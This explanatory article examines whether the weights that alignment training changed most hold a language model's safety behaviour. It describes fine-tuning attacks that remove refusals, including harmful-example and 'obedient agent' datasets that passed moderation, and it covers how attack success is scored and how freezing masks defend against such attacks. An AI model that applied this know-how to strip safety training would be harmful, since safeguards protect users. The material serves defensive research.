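# Weight change from the base model as a guide to where alignment is stored

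## Base models, aligned models and fine-tuning attacks

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. This further training changes numbers inside the network, and anyone with copies from before and after can subtract one from the other to see which numbers changed. One hypothesis in safety research is that the numbers that changed most produce the model's safe behavior. A direct test is to hold those numbers fixed while training the model to stop refusing.

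### Weights and the two updates

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers, most of which are stored in matrices. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, multiplies it by several matrices and passes the result to the next layer. For one matrix the operation is h = Wx, where x is the incoming list, W is the matrix, each entry of which is a single weight, and h is the outgoing list. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) counts six such matrices per layer: four in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and two in the next part, which processes each token separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights. Some safety papers call a single weight a "neuron", a word that elsewhere means a whole row or column.

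A base model has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. An aligned model is the result of further instruction, preference and safety training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the Allen Institute for AI trained its 32-billion-parameter base model for about 47 days on more than five trillion tokens, then took about nine more days to turn it into a finished reasoning model. The later training had three stages, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what a model was trained on, defines for the previous generation of Olmo models. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good responses to a collection of prompts. Direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own answers,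 and a fixed rule checks them to determine the reward.

These stages do not contribute equally to safety. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a standard set of unsafe requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and the model after supervised fine-tuning did so 3.0% of the time. Preference training raised the rate again, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 3.9% in the final Instruct model. Almost all of the safety gain came in the first stage, but all three stages changed the weights, and they did so to teach mathematics, coding and conversation as well as refusal.

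Two differences between sets of weights matter for everything that follows:

- The **alignment update** is the aligned model's weights minus the base model's weights, entry by entry.
- The **attack update** is the attacked model's weights minus the aligned model's weights, entry by entry.

Suppose one weight is 0.400 in the base model, 0.430 in the aligned model and 0.425 after an attack. Its alignment update is +0.030 and its attack update is −0.005, so the attack has moved it a sixth of the way back toward its base value. An attack need not reverse alignment training in this way. It could leave this weight alone and change others that alignment training barely touched. The hypothesis uses the alignment update to identify important weights and predicts what happens during an attack, so confusing the two updates would obscure what it claims.

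These terms are easy to confuse because the literature uses them inconsistently. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, uses "base models" for models that the user has not yet customized, which are aligned models in the sense used here. Other authors call the aligned model "pretrained" because it exists before their own experiment begins. Even a true base model may have been trained on some instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included some in a late stage of base training, so an alignment update computed from their base model leaves out whatever the network learned from that data.

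### How a fine-tuning attack works

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset and usually for an honest purpose, such as adapting a chatbot to a company's documents. A fine-tuning attack uses the same procedure to make an aligned model comply with harmful requests. The attacker collects harmful requests and pairs each with a compliant answer. For each pair, the training program computes how probable the model finds that answer, and then computes the gradient, which tells it how a small change in each weight would alter that probability. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that makes the answer more likely, and repeats. Formally, if θ stands for the aligned model's weights, the program looks for the change Δθ that minimizes the sum, over all examples, of

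−log p(answer | system prompt, request; θ + Δθ).

Here Δθ is the attack update. The number of training examples is the dose.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. They attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat through its downloadable weights. They tested both models on 330 harmful instructions that did not overlap with the training data. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst possible harmfulness score before and after fine-tuning.

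| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples (worst of three training lengths) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

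The ten-example attack cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama-2. The "obedient agent" examples contained nothing toxic. They gave the model a new name and trained it to begin its replies to innocent requests with a promise of obedience. Users who trained on Alpaca or Dolly, which are larger collections of everyday instructions, also removed some of the model's refusals without meaning to, though far fewer than an attacker would.

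Why harmless data does this is less clear. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model itself had written. Training on the model's own answers did much less damage, which suggests that the damage comes from the new content of the data rather than from training itself.

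Many attackers, like many ordinary users, train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the method of Hu and colleagues. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the dimension B and A share) of 16, the attacker trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Newer models than GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 have the same weakness. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, including some base models and five models with published defences. Eight of the attacks change weights, and the ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it answers. For each pair of model and attack, the team searched over 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a general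 knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack could also badly damage a model's abilities, and the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on that test. Within the limit, at least one attack on each of the 21 models raised its harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models were no more resistant, and fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 64 harmful examples raised its harmfulness to 0.93. The team also built defended models with seven published methods, but none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

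### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with, as judged by a stated scorer. The choice of scorer matters a good deal because there are different kinds of scorers.

The simplest scorer is a list of refusal phrases. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase on the list, such as "I'm sorry", and as compliance otherwise. A judge model is a second language model that evaluates whether a reply is harmful, given the request. Some judges, such as Llama Guard, give a yes or no. Others use a scale, such as the GPT-4 judge of Qi and colleagues, which grades replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmfulness rates in the table count only replies graded 5. StrongREJECT, the scale behind the TamperBench figures, combines whether the model refused with how specific and convincing its answer was, so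 an average score of 0.74 does not mean the model complied with 74% of requests.

Phrase lists and judges can give very different results for the same model. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues' phrase list counted 44.6% of its replies as compliant, while their GPT-4 judge gave the worst score to 31.8%. One reason is that a safe reply may contain no apology. When asked for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism, a fine-tuned model wrote one concluding that no such link exists, and the phrase list marked this as compliance. The phrase list can also give the lower figure. After the attack with ten harmful examples, it gave 77.0% against the judge's 88.8%, so no fixed correction will convert one score into the other.

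Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same problem at larger scale in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They checked 91,090 replies to harmful requests both for refusal phrases and with Llama Guard, and the two methods disagreed on 9,653. In 92% of these disagreements, the reply contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. They therefore report refusal and harm as separate outcomes and never infer one from the other.

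The result also depends on the judge model. Hossain and colleagues scored attacked versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two implementations of StrongREJECT and obtained averages of 0.85 and 0.76 across the malicious attacks. As a partial check, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of prompt-based attacks, compared four judges with human annotators on undefended models and found accuracies between 0.69 and 0.82.

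Overall accuracy does not settle the matter either, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. They wrote about attacks through prompts and did not cover fine-tuning, but the arithmetic does not depend on the method of attack. It applies wherever a defence changes the style of a model's replies as well as their harmfulness.

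Compliance rates also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning recipe five times with different random seeds, and in the most extreme case compliance ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. They also found that some replies scored as compliant were nearly harmless. A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence, and rates from papers that use different scorers are hard to compare.

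### Freezing, and who can impose it

Freezing means blocking all updates to selected weights during training. In ordinary training a weight w with gradient g becomes w − ηg after one step, where η is a small number, the learning rate. To freeze part of the network, the program keeps a mask, a list with a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for every other, and applies

w − η(1 − m)g,

where m is the weight's entry in the mask. A weight with m = 1 stays exactly where it was. Some training algorithms also shrink every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient, so a proper freeze has to block that change too. The mask can pick out scattered single weights or cover whole layers.

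Hu and colleagues use "frozen" in a second sense that can mislead. They call the original matrix W₀ frozen during adapter training, but the model computes with W₀ + BA, and the product BA can alter every entry of the sum. To protect a layer, a freeze has to keep the combined weights fixed, for instance by allowing no adapter on that layer.

Whether freezing parameters can protect anyone depends on who runs the training. In a fine-tuning service, the user uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the user gets access to the result but not its weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes over the data. The provider can therefore freeze any parameters it chooses. This defence is useful because it does not depend on detecting bad data, which is unreliable. In 2023 none of the moderation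 tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the "obedient agent" examples. Lee and colleagues state that their freezing experiments assume a provider who controls the run and can deny the attacker access to some of the parameters.

When the weights are downloadable, however, whoever has the file runs the training program and can delete the line that applies the mask freezing the selected weights. Hossain and colleagues note more generally that defences which act during or after fine-tuning depend on central control, so developers of open-weight models cannot enforce them. For open weights, a freeze is only a diagnostic experiment, but it can still show whether an attack needs the selected weights to succeed.

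If safety sits in a small set of weights, protecting that set should protect safety. To test this, a researcher gives every weight an importance score, freezes the top fraction, repeats the attack and checks whether the model still refuses. Freezing any weights leaves the attacker with fewer to train, so the experiment needs a control that freezes the same number of weights, chosen at random or from elsewhere in the network. The hypothesis gains support if freezing the chosen set protects refusal and freezing the control set does not. If the attack succeeds anyway, the top-scoring weights may be the wrong ones, or they may be the right ones and training may have produced the same behaviour by changing weights that were not frozen.

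## How weights are ranked by their change from the base model

The simplest importance score for a weight is plain change, the absolute value of its alignment update, so a rise of 0.030 and a fall of 0.030 score the same. Other scores add information about what the weight does when the model refuses, and they can rank the same weights very differently.

### From two checkpoints to a mask

Ranking by plain change takes four steps:

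1. Subtract the base model from the aligned model to get the alignment update Δ. The two models must have the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Take the absolute value |Δ| of every entry.
3. Choose a fraction to select, such as the top 5%, and find the threshold, which is the smallest |Δ| inside that fraction.
4. Write a 1 in the mask wherever |Δ| reaches the threshold and a 0 everywhere else.

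The researcher also has to decide which weights to rank against each other. One threshold for the whole model ranks all the weights together, so a matrix that changed a lot can fill most of the mask, and one that changed little may get no entries. A threshold per matrix selects the same fraction of each matrix, so the mask includes weights from every layer, even those that alignment training barely changed. A threshold per row selects the same fraction of each row. In h = Wx, row i of W holds all the weights that feed output i, so this spreads the mask evenly over the outputs.

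Which weights rank highest depends on whether they are compared within a matrix, within a row or across the whole model. Suppose the weights in a two-row matrix changed by 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05 in the first row and by 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 in the second. The top quarter of the matrix is 0.10 and 0.08, both in the first row. The top quarter of each row is 0.10 and 0.03, although every weight in the first row changed by more than 0.03. If every weight in a larger matrix in the same model had changed by 0.20, a whole-model threshold might select nothing from this matrix.

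In *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021) adapted multilingual models to new languages and ranked all the weights by absolute change. The vast majority of the top-ranked weights were in the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and selecting them hurt the adapted models. In these models, the same table also turned the last layer's output back into token predictions, and the team suspected that its closeness to the output explained the large changes. They therefore split the table into an input copy and an output copy, and held the output copy fixed before ranking the weights.

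Pruning, which shrinks a network by setting unimportant weights to zero, shows most clearly how much the grouping matters. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, starting with the smallest, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The intact model had a perplexity of 5.68. Using the same importance score each time, they got a perplexity of 17.29 when they ranked weights within a whole matrix, 13.41 within a row and 8.86 within a column. In image classifiers, however, they found no such advantage for rows over whole matrices. These figures do not carry over directly to freezing masks, which select the highest-ranked weights rather than the lowest, but anyone comparing two importance scores should hold the grouping constant.

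### Earlier uses of the ranking

Researchers ranked weights by their change long before anyone applied the idea to refusal. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) compares several rules for choosing small subnetworks that can learn a task on their own when training restarts from their original values. One rule, "movement", keeps the weights that moved furthest during training, and another, "magnitude increase", keeps those whose absolute value grew most. The two rules differ on weights that changed sign. A weight that goes from −0.05 to 0.01 has moved by 0.06, but its absolute value has fallen by 0.04. Subnetworks chosen by either rule could match or exceed the original network. Ansell and colleagues borrowed the movement rule for language models, but they trained the top-ranked weights and froze all the others, which is the reverse of what a safety test does.

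The question of where a model stores what it learned in fine-tuning comes from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million weights, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then copied a few of the fine-tuned weights back into the original model, an operation they called grafting:

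θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre.

Here θ_pre is the base model, θ_ft is the fine-tuned model, γ is the mask and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If the grafted model performs almost as well as the fine-tuned one, the weights in the mask are enough to produce the skill. θ_ft was fine-tuned for a single classification task. It had no refusal training and was not an aligned chatbot.

The paper used plain weight change as a baseline. It described this approach as naive because the weights selected were neither few nor closely tied to the task. Its own method started with the weights that had changed most, then used task data to add or drop weights to reduce the grafted model's errors. The mask marking the selected weights is a list of zeros and ones, which has no gradient, so the search let each entry vary smoothly between 0 and 1. The final masks held at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than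 8,500. With the larger training sets, the grafted models averaged 91.3% on single-sentence tasks, against 92.0% for full fine-tuning, and 80.9% on two-sentence tasks, against 84.3%. Masks of that size chosen by plain change did much worse.

Panigrahi and colleagues also reported that the starting mask agreed with the final one at many positions. Some agreement was bound to remain because the search began from that mask and took only a few steps, so this is not strong evidence in favour of plain change.

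In a follow-up, *Localize-and-Stitch*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined several fine-tuned models into one by copying over only the important weights of each. With a little labelled data, they could learn a mask that selected 1% of a model's weights, and these recovered 99% of its fine-tuned performance. Their "dataless" version needs no labelled data and selects the 5% of weights that changed most from the base model. This version generally needed a larger share of the weights to match a learned mask.

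For safety research, the main advantage of ranking by plain change is that it requires only two checkpoints and a subtraction. The researcher needs no harmful prompts, refusals, gradients or judge model, so the ranking cannot depend on which harmful requests someone happened to collect. *AsFT* (2025), a defence for fine-tuning, starts from the same subtraction. It treats the aligned model minus the base model as an "alignment direction" that represents the vendor's safety work, and splits a user's update into parts relative to that direction. *AsFT* criticises data-driven defences because good datasets are expensive and can be biased. It uses the direction of the whole update instead of ranking single weights, but both methods assume that what changed in alignment training is mostly safety.

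Researchers don't agree on what fraction of weights to select. Values in this literature range from 0.01% to more than 20%, and ranking weights by plain change gives no natural cutoff.

### Scores that use the loss

Plain change measures how far a weight moved, but not what the move did to the model's behaviour. Measuring that takes data and a loss. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, collected harmful requests together with the refusals that Llama-2-7B-chat gave to them. For each pair the loss is

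L = −log p(refusal | request),

which is small when the model is likely to give that refusal. Let w be one weight of the aligned model and g the gradient of L with respect to it. If a researcher shifts this weight by a small amount δ and leaves all others alone, the first-order expansion of the loss gives

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ g · δ.

Several importance scores are the absolute value of this product, and they differ in the choice of δ.

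If the researcher resets the weight to its base value, then δ = −Δ and the score is |Δ · g|, the absolute value of the change times the gradient. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) introduced this formula as Safety Information Localization (SIL) in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*. They wanted to find the weights through which an attack works, so the model they call "pretrained" is an aligned one, their Δ is the attack update, and their data pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. Their baseline, "Weight-Diff", uses only the size of the attack update. Both formulas apply to the alignment update if Δ is instead the change from the base model to the aligned model.

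Setting the weight to zero means δ = −w, which gives |w · g|, weight times gradient. This is SNIP, which Lee, Ajanthan and Torr designed in *SNIP* (2018) for pruning networks before training. They gave each connection a switch c, so that its weight became c · w, and wanted to measure how the loss changes when c goes from 1 to 0. Because turning off each connection in turn would take a separate pass over the data for each weight, they instead took the derivative of the loss with respect to c at c = 1. By the chain rule, this derivative equals w · g (*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, 2022), and one forward and backward pass computes it for all weights. Poppi and colleagues observe that SNIP is the special case of SIL in which the weight's other value is zero. Wei and colleagues computed SNIP on their refusals, using only the aligned model.

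Other choices of δ give other scores. Using the gradient alone, |g|, is equivalent to shifting every weight by the same amount. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, consider this unrealistic because weights in different layers and modules have different spreads. Their Expected Safety Impact (ESI) score sets δ to σ, the weight's standard deviation as estimated from a single checkpoint. They also replace the loss with a judge model's probability that the reply is safe. Gradients can't pass through the sampling of a single token, so they give the judge a soft mixture of tokens instead.

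Ranking weights by the size of their change alone, |Δ|, also follows from this expansion if refusal is equally sensitive to every weight. In that case |g| is the same for all of them, so |Δ| and |Δ · g| give the same ranking.

| Score | Absolute value of | Shift that it represents | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain change | Δ | Back to the base value, with equal gradients everywhere | Base and aligned models |
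| SIL, applied to alignment | Δ · g | Back to the base value | Base and aligned models, data |
| SNIP | w · g | To zero | Aligned model, data |
| Gradient alone | g | The same for every weight | Aligned model, data |
| ESI | σ · g | One standard deviation | Aligned model, harmful prompts, judge model |

A weight's score also depends on whether researchers take the absolute value before or after averaging over examples. If one refusal gives a weight a gradient of +0.3 and another gives it −0.3, the average gradient is zero. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr differentiate the average loss, so this weight would score zero. Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example before averaging, which gives an average gradient size of 0.3.

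All these formulas are accurate only for small shifts, because they omit the next term of the expansion, ½Hδ², where H is the curvature of the loss at that weight. Setting a weight of 1.20 to zero is a large shift, while restoring its base value is usually a small one, so the approximation should be more accurate for SIL than for SNIP. The omitted term also gives some justification for ranking by plain change. If alignment training has brought the gradients close to zero, and H is positive and about equal everywhere, restoring a weight raises the loss by about ½HΔ², which gives the same ranking as |Δ|. In a real network, neither condition is likely to hold exactly.

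Wanda, the score that Sun and colleagues introduced for pruning, has a different basis. It measures the effect on a layer's own output instead of the final loss. Setting the weight in row i and column j to zero changes output i by that weight times input j, for every token. Combined over all tokens, the size of this effect is

|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the summed squares of input j. A weight of 0.2 on an input of norm 50 scores 10, and a weight of 1.0 on an input of norm 3 scores only 3. Such differences are common in large language models, where a few internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda needs only a forward pass, with no gradients. To adapt it to safety, Wei and colleagues ran the model on their refusals and counted only the inputs at the tokens of the reply. The formula leaves out what later layers do with the output, however, so a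 weight can score highly without affecting whether the model refuses.

### Four weights, three rankings

A small example shows how far the scores can disagree. The gradients are those of the refusal loss at the aligned weights.

| Weight | Base value | Aligned value | Gradient | Plain change | Change × gradient | Weight × gradient (SNIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.01 | **0.10** | 0.001 | 0.009 |
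| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.156 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.06 | **0.012** | 0.002 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | **0.300** |

Ranking by plain change puts weight 1 first because it moved furthest, although restoring it to 0.80 would alter the loss by only about 0.001. Ranking by change times gradient puts weight 3 first, because the loss is twenty times as sensitive to it as to weight 1. SNIP ranks weight 3 last because its aligned value is almost zero, so removing it is a much smaller shift than restoring it to −0.05. SNIP ranks weight 4 first, although alignment training never moved it. Any score that has Δ as a factor gives weight 4 a zero, however much refusal depends on it.

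If the mask holds two of the four weights, plain change selects weights 1 and 3, and SNIP selects weights 2 and 4. Because the two scores can select entirely different weights, an attack that succeeds against a freeze based on SNIP is weak evidence about a freeze based on plain change. Comparing the scores in real models requires experiments, and the most direct are removal and transplant tests.

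Taking the absolute value also removes the sign. Weights 1, 2 and 3 all increased and have positive gradients, so moving any of them back toward its base value would at first lower the refusal loss and make refusal slightly more likely. A high score means that a weight influences refusal, in either direction.

### What plain change cannot tell

The most obvious problem is that the alignment update includes everything the later training taught, not only refusal, so a weight may have moved because the model learned to write numbered lists. Freezing a mask full of such weights might leave refusal unprotected, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that protecting the safety weights does not work. Or it might slow the attack only because the attacker's examples also train the model to follow instructions, and the experimenter would wrongly credit the protection of safety weights.

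Another problem comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Under plain gradient descent each step is ηg, so a weight with a larger gradient moves further, and the total change carries some information about how much the weight mattered to the loss. Most developers of language models instead use Adam or a close relative. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and takes a step of roughly

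η · m / √v.

If a weight's gradient stays constant at g, Adam's running averages settle at m = g and √v = |g|, so each step has size η, the learning rate, whatever the size of g. With a learning rate of 0.00001, weights with steady gradients of 1.0 and 0.001 both move 0.01 in a thousand steps, but the first weight's move changes the loss a thousand times as much. A weight whose gradient keeps flipping between +1 and −1 hardly moves at all. Plain change under Adam therefore mainly reflects how consistently the gradient pointed one way. The common variant AdamW also shrinks weights in proportion to their size, so a large weight can change even without a gradient.

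Panigrahi and colleagues found signs of this problem in their own models. They could find tiny sets of weights that carried a skill after training with plain stochastic gradient descent. After training on a single task with AdamW, they could find such sets only if they had added a penalty on the total distance the weights moved, even when they learned the masks from data. But a model they trained with AdamW on several tasks at once did yield small, task-specific masks without any penalty, so the optimizer alone does not explain the difference. They speculated that having to do well on many tasks encourages a network to keep the skills apart. An aligned chat model also learns many tasks at once, so it is hard to say which of the two cases it resembles.

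Plain change also depends on the scale of the weights, which can be arbitrary. In many networks, one can multiply a set of weights by ten and divide the weights that follow by ten without changing any output. The changes in the first set are then ten times larger, so a whole-model threshold selects more of them. This rescaling doesn't affect change times gradient or SNIP, because the gradients in the first set shrink by the same factor of ten. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr made the related objection that layers that rescale their inputs can distort a ranking of weights by size.

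A weight can also matter for alignment without changing during alignment training. Wei and colleagues point out that to decline a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognize that it is illegal and then phrase a refusal. The first two abilities may come largely from pretraining, and alignment training may only have connected them to a new response. Even before alignment training, the Olmo 3 base model avoided unsafe answers to most unsafe requests, though a base model can do that without refusing, for instance by drifting off the subject. If a model learns to recognize harm in pretraining, the weights it uses to do so would have an alignment update near zero, and low-precision storage can round a small update to exactly zero. An attacker could disable refusal by changing those weights, and a mask built from plain change would leave them free to move.

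A more basic objection applies to every score that treats weights one at a time. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that safety is spread over many entries of a matrix, and that the usual row and column coordinates are a poor choice for isolating it. For example, if an update adds 0.05 to all four entries of a two-by-two matrix, the entries tie when ranked by plain change, and a mask with two entries covers half of the squared change. If the matrix's inputs are instead described in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same update becomes two entries of about 0.071 and two zeros, and a mask with two entries covers all of it.

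Kim and colleagues derive new coordinates from the model's internal activity on harmful prompts paired with refusals, then score each coordinate by its gradient and freeze the top fraction in each layer. If they are right, when freezing individual weights fails, it may be because the safety-relevant part of the update is compact but lies along directions that each combine many weights. Finding those directions requires refusal data, which ranking weights by their change from the base model does not.

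### Separating safety from the rest of the update

The cleanest way to separate the effects mixed together in the update is to train two copies of the same base model. A developer would train one copy only to be helpful, and the other on the same data with some of the harmless examples replaced by harmful requests and refusals. Both runs would use the same number of steps, order of examples and settings. Subtracting the helpful-only model's weights from the other's would cancel much of what the two have in common, such as formatting and general instruction following.

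Two more runs would make the comparison more convincing. Repeating the helpful-only run with a different random seed would show how much weights differ by chance, since a difference no larger than that is not evidence of anything. Training a model to decline a harmless topic, such as gardening, would help separate the habit of apologizing from the recognition of harm. Even with these runs, the comparison would find only weights that refusal training moved, so it would still miss weight 4 in the example.

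Outside researchers who cannot train such pairs can sometimes narrow the update by using checkpoints saved between training stages. In Olmo 3, almost all of the safety gain came from supervised fine-tuning. Subtracting the base model's weights from those saved after that stage would exclude the changes made by preference training and reinforcement learning, but the update would still include changes related to ordinary instruction following as well as refusal.

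With data for each task, a researcher can try to sort a single model's weights by task, and there is some evidence that this can work. Panigrahi and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on eight datasets at once and then learned a separate mask for each, whereas ranking the weights by change alone would have produced one list for all eight. The masks barely overlapped, and grafting one of them improved mainly its own task and a few similar ones. So a single update can hold several skills in largely separate weights, at least for classification in a small model.

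Wei and colleagues sort weights with a set difference. They compute one SNIP score on refusals and another on ordinary instructions from which they have removed safety-related examples. In each row of each matrix they take the top q% by the refusal score and discard any weight that is also in the top p% by the ordinary score. What remains is

S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p).

This isolates weights that matter for refusal and little else, which suits the aim of removing safety while keeping the model useful. But the mask excludes some weights that refusal depends on, such as those that help the model both understand ordinary requests and recognize harmful ones. In an experiment that freezes the masked weights, the attacker can still change these.

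## What alignment training changes in a model's weights

Freezing the weights that changed most makes the most sense if alignment training changes a few weights a lot and the rest very little. Researchers can check this without running an attack. They count the weights that differ between two checkpoints, measure how many independent directions the difference spans, and test whether those directions are specifically related to safety.

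### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, a term they use broadly to include preference methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO). Across seven algorithms and ten models, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

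The changed weights were spread across the layers, and nearly every matrix had a similar share of them. Only the small layer-normalization weights, which rescale the numbers passing between layers, stayed almost entirely unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that how many weights change in training depends mainly on how closely the training data resemble what the model would already write, and less on the type of algorithm. When they ran DPO on data unfamiliar to the model, only about 7% of the weights stayed the same, compared with about 90% when they ran supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it, 68.8% without). The conclusion fits the finding of Fraser and colleagues that training on a model's own answers does less damage to refusal.

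They also repeated two training runs from the same starting point, freezing every weight that had not changed in the first run. The restricted runs scored slightly higher than the originals, 41.9 against 40.3 on average for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for a reinforcement learning method called PRIME. The final weights all matched the originals to within 0.0001. This is a loose test because a weight moving by 0.000001 per step, a common rate in reinforcement learning, needs a hundred steps in one direction to move that far. Still, the weights that changed were enough to reproduce the training. The experiment does not show what would happen if a researcher froze the weights that changed and trained the rest.

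A more basic problem for refusal is that most of these pairs start from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison covers only the last part of the alignment update. In Olmo 3, almost all of the safety gain came in the supervised stage. Supervised updates also tend to be much larger. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that in reasoning models, the overall updates from supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's answers) were 10 to 100 times as large as those from reinforcement learning. If chat models are similar, subtracting the base model from the aligned model gives a dense update that mostly reflects supervised fine-tuning, and the sparse changes from later stages would hardly show in a ranking by size.

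### What rounding hides

Much of the sparsity depends on how computers store the weights. Most released models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 7 bits for the digits. It can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. The gap is about 0.0078 just above 1.0 and about 0.00006 near 0.01.

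If training adds 0.0001 to a weight of 1.0, the change is far less than half the gap between neighboring values that can be stored, so the weight rounds back to 1.0. Near 0.01 the gaps are smaller, and the same change is more than a whole gap, so the stored value changes. In general, an update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value.

Reinforcement learning usually takes steps much smaller than that. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. The median weight in these models was between 0.010 and 0.018. They estimate that a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the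 same direction before its stored value changes.

Training programs commonly keep a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, where steps too small to change the 16-bit copy can still accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compares the two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model in five reinforcement learning setups and attributes the sparsity to the conversion to bfloat16, not to the 32-bit update. Fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 values changed between synchronizations, compared with 2.4% in another 16-bit format that has three more bits for the digits.

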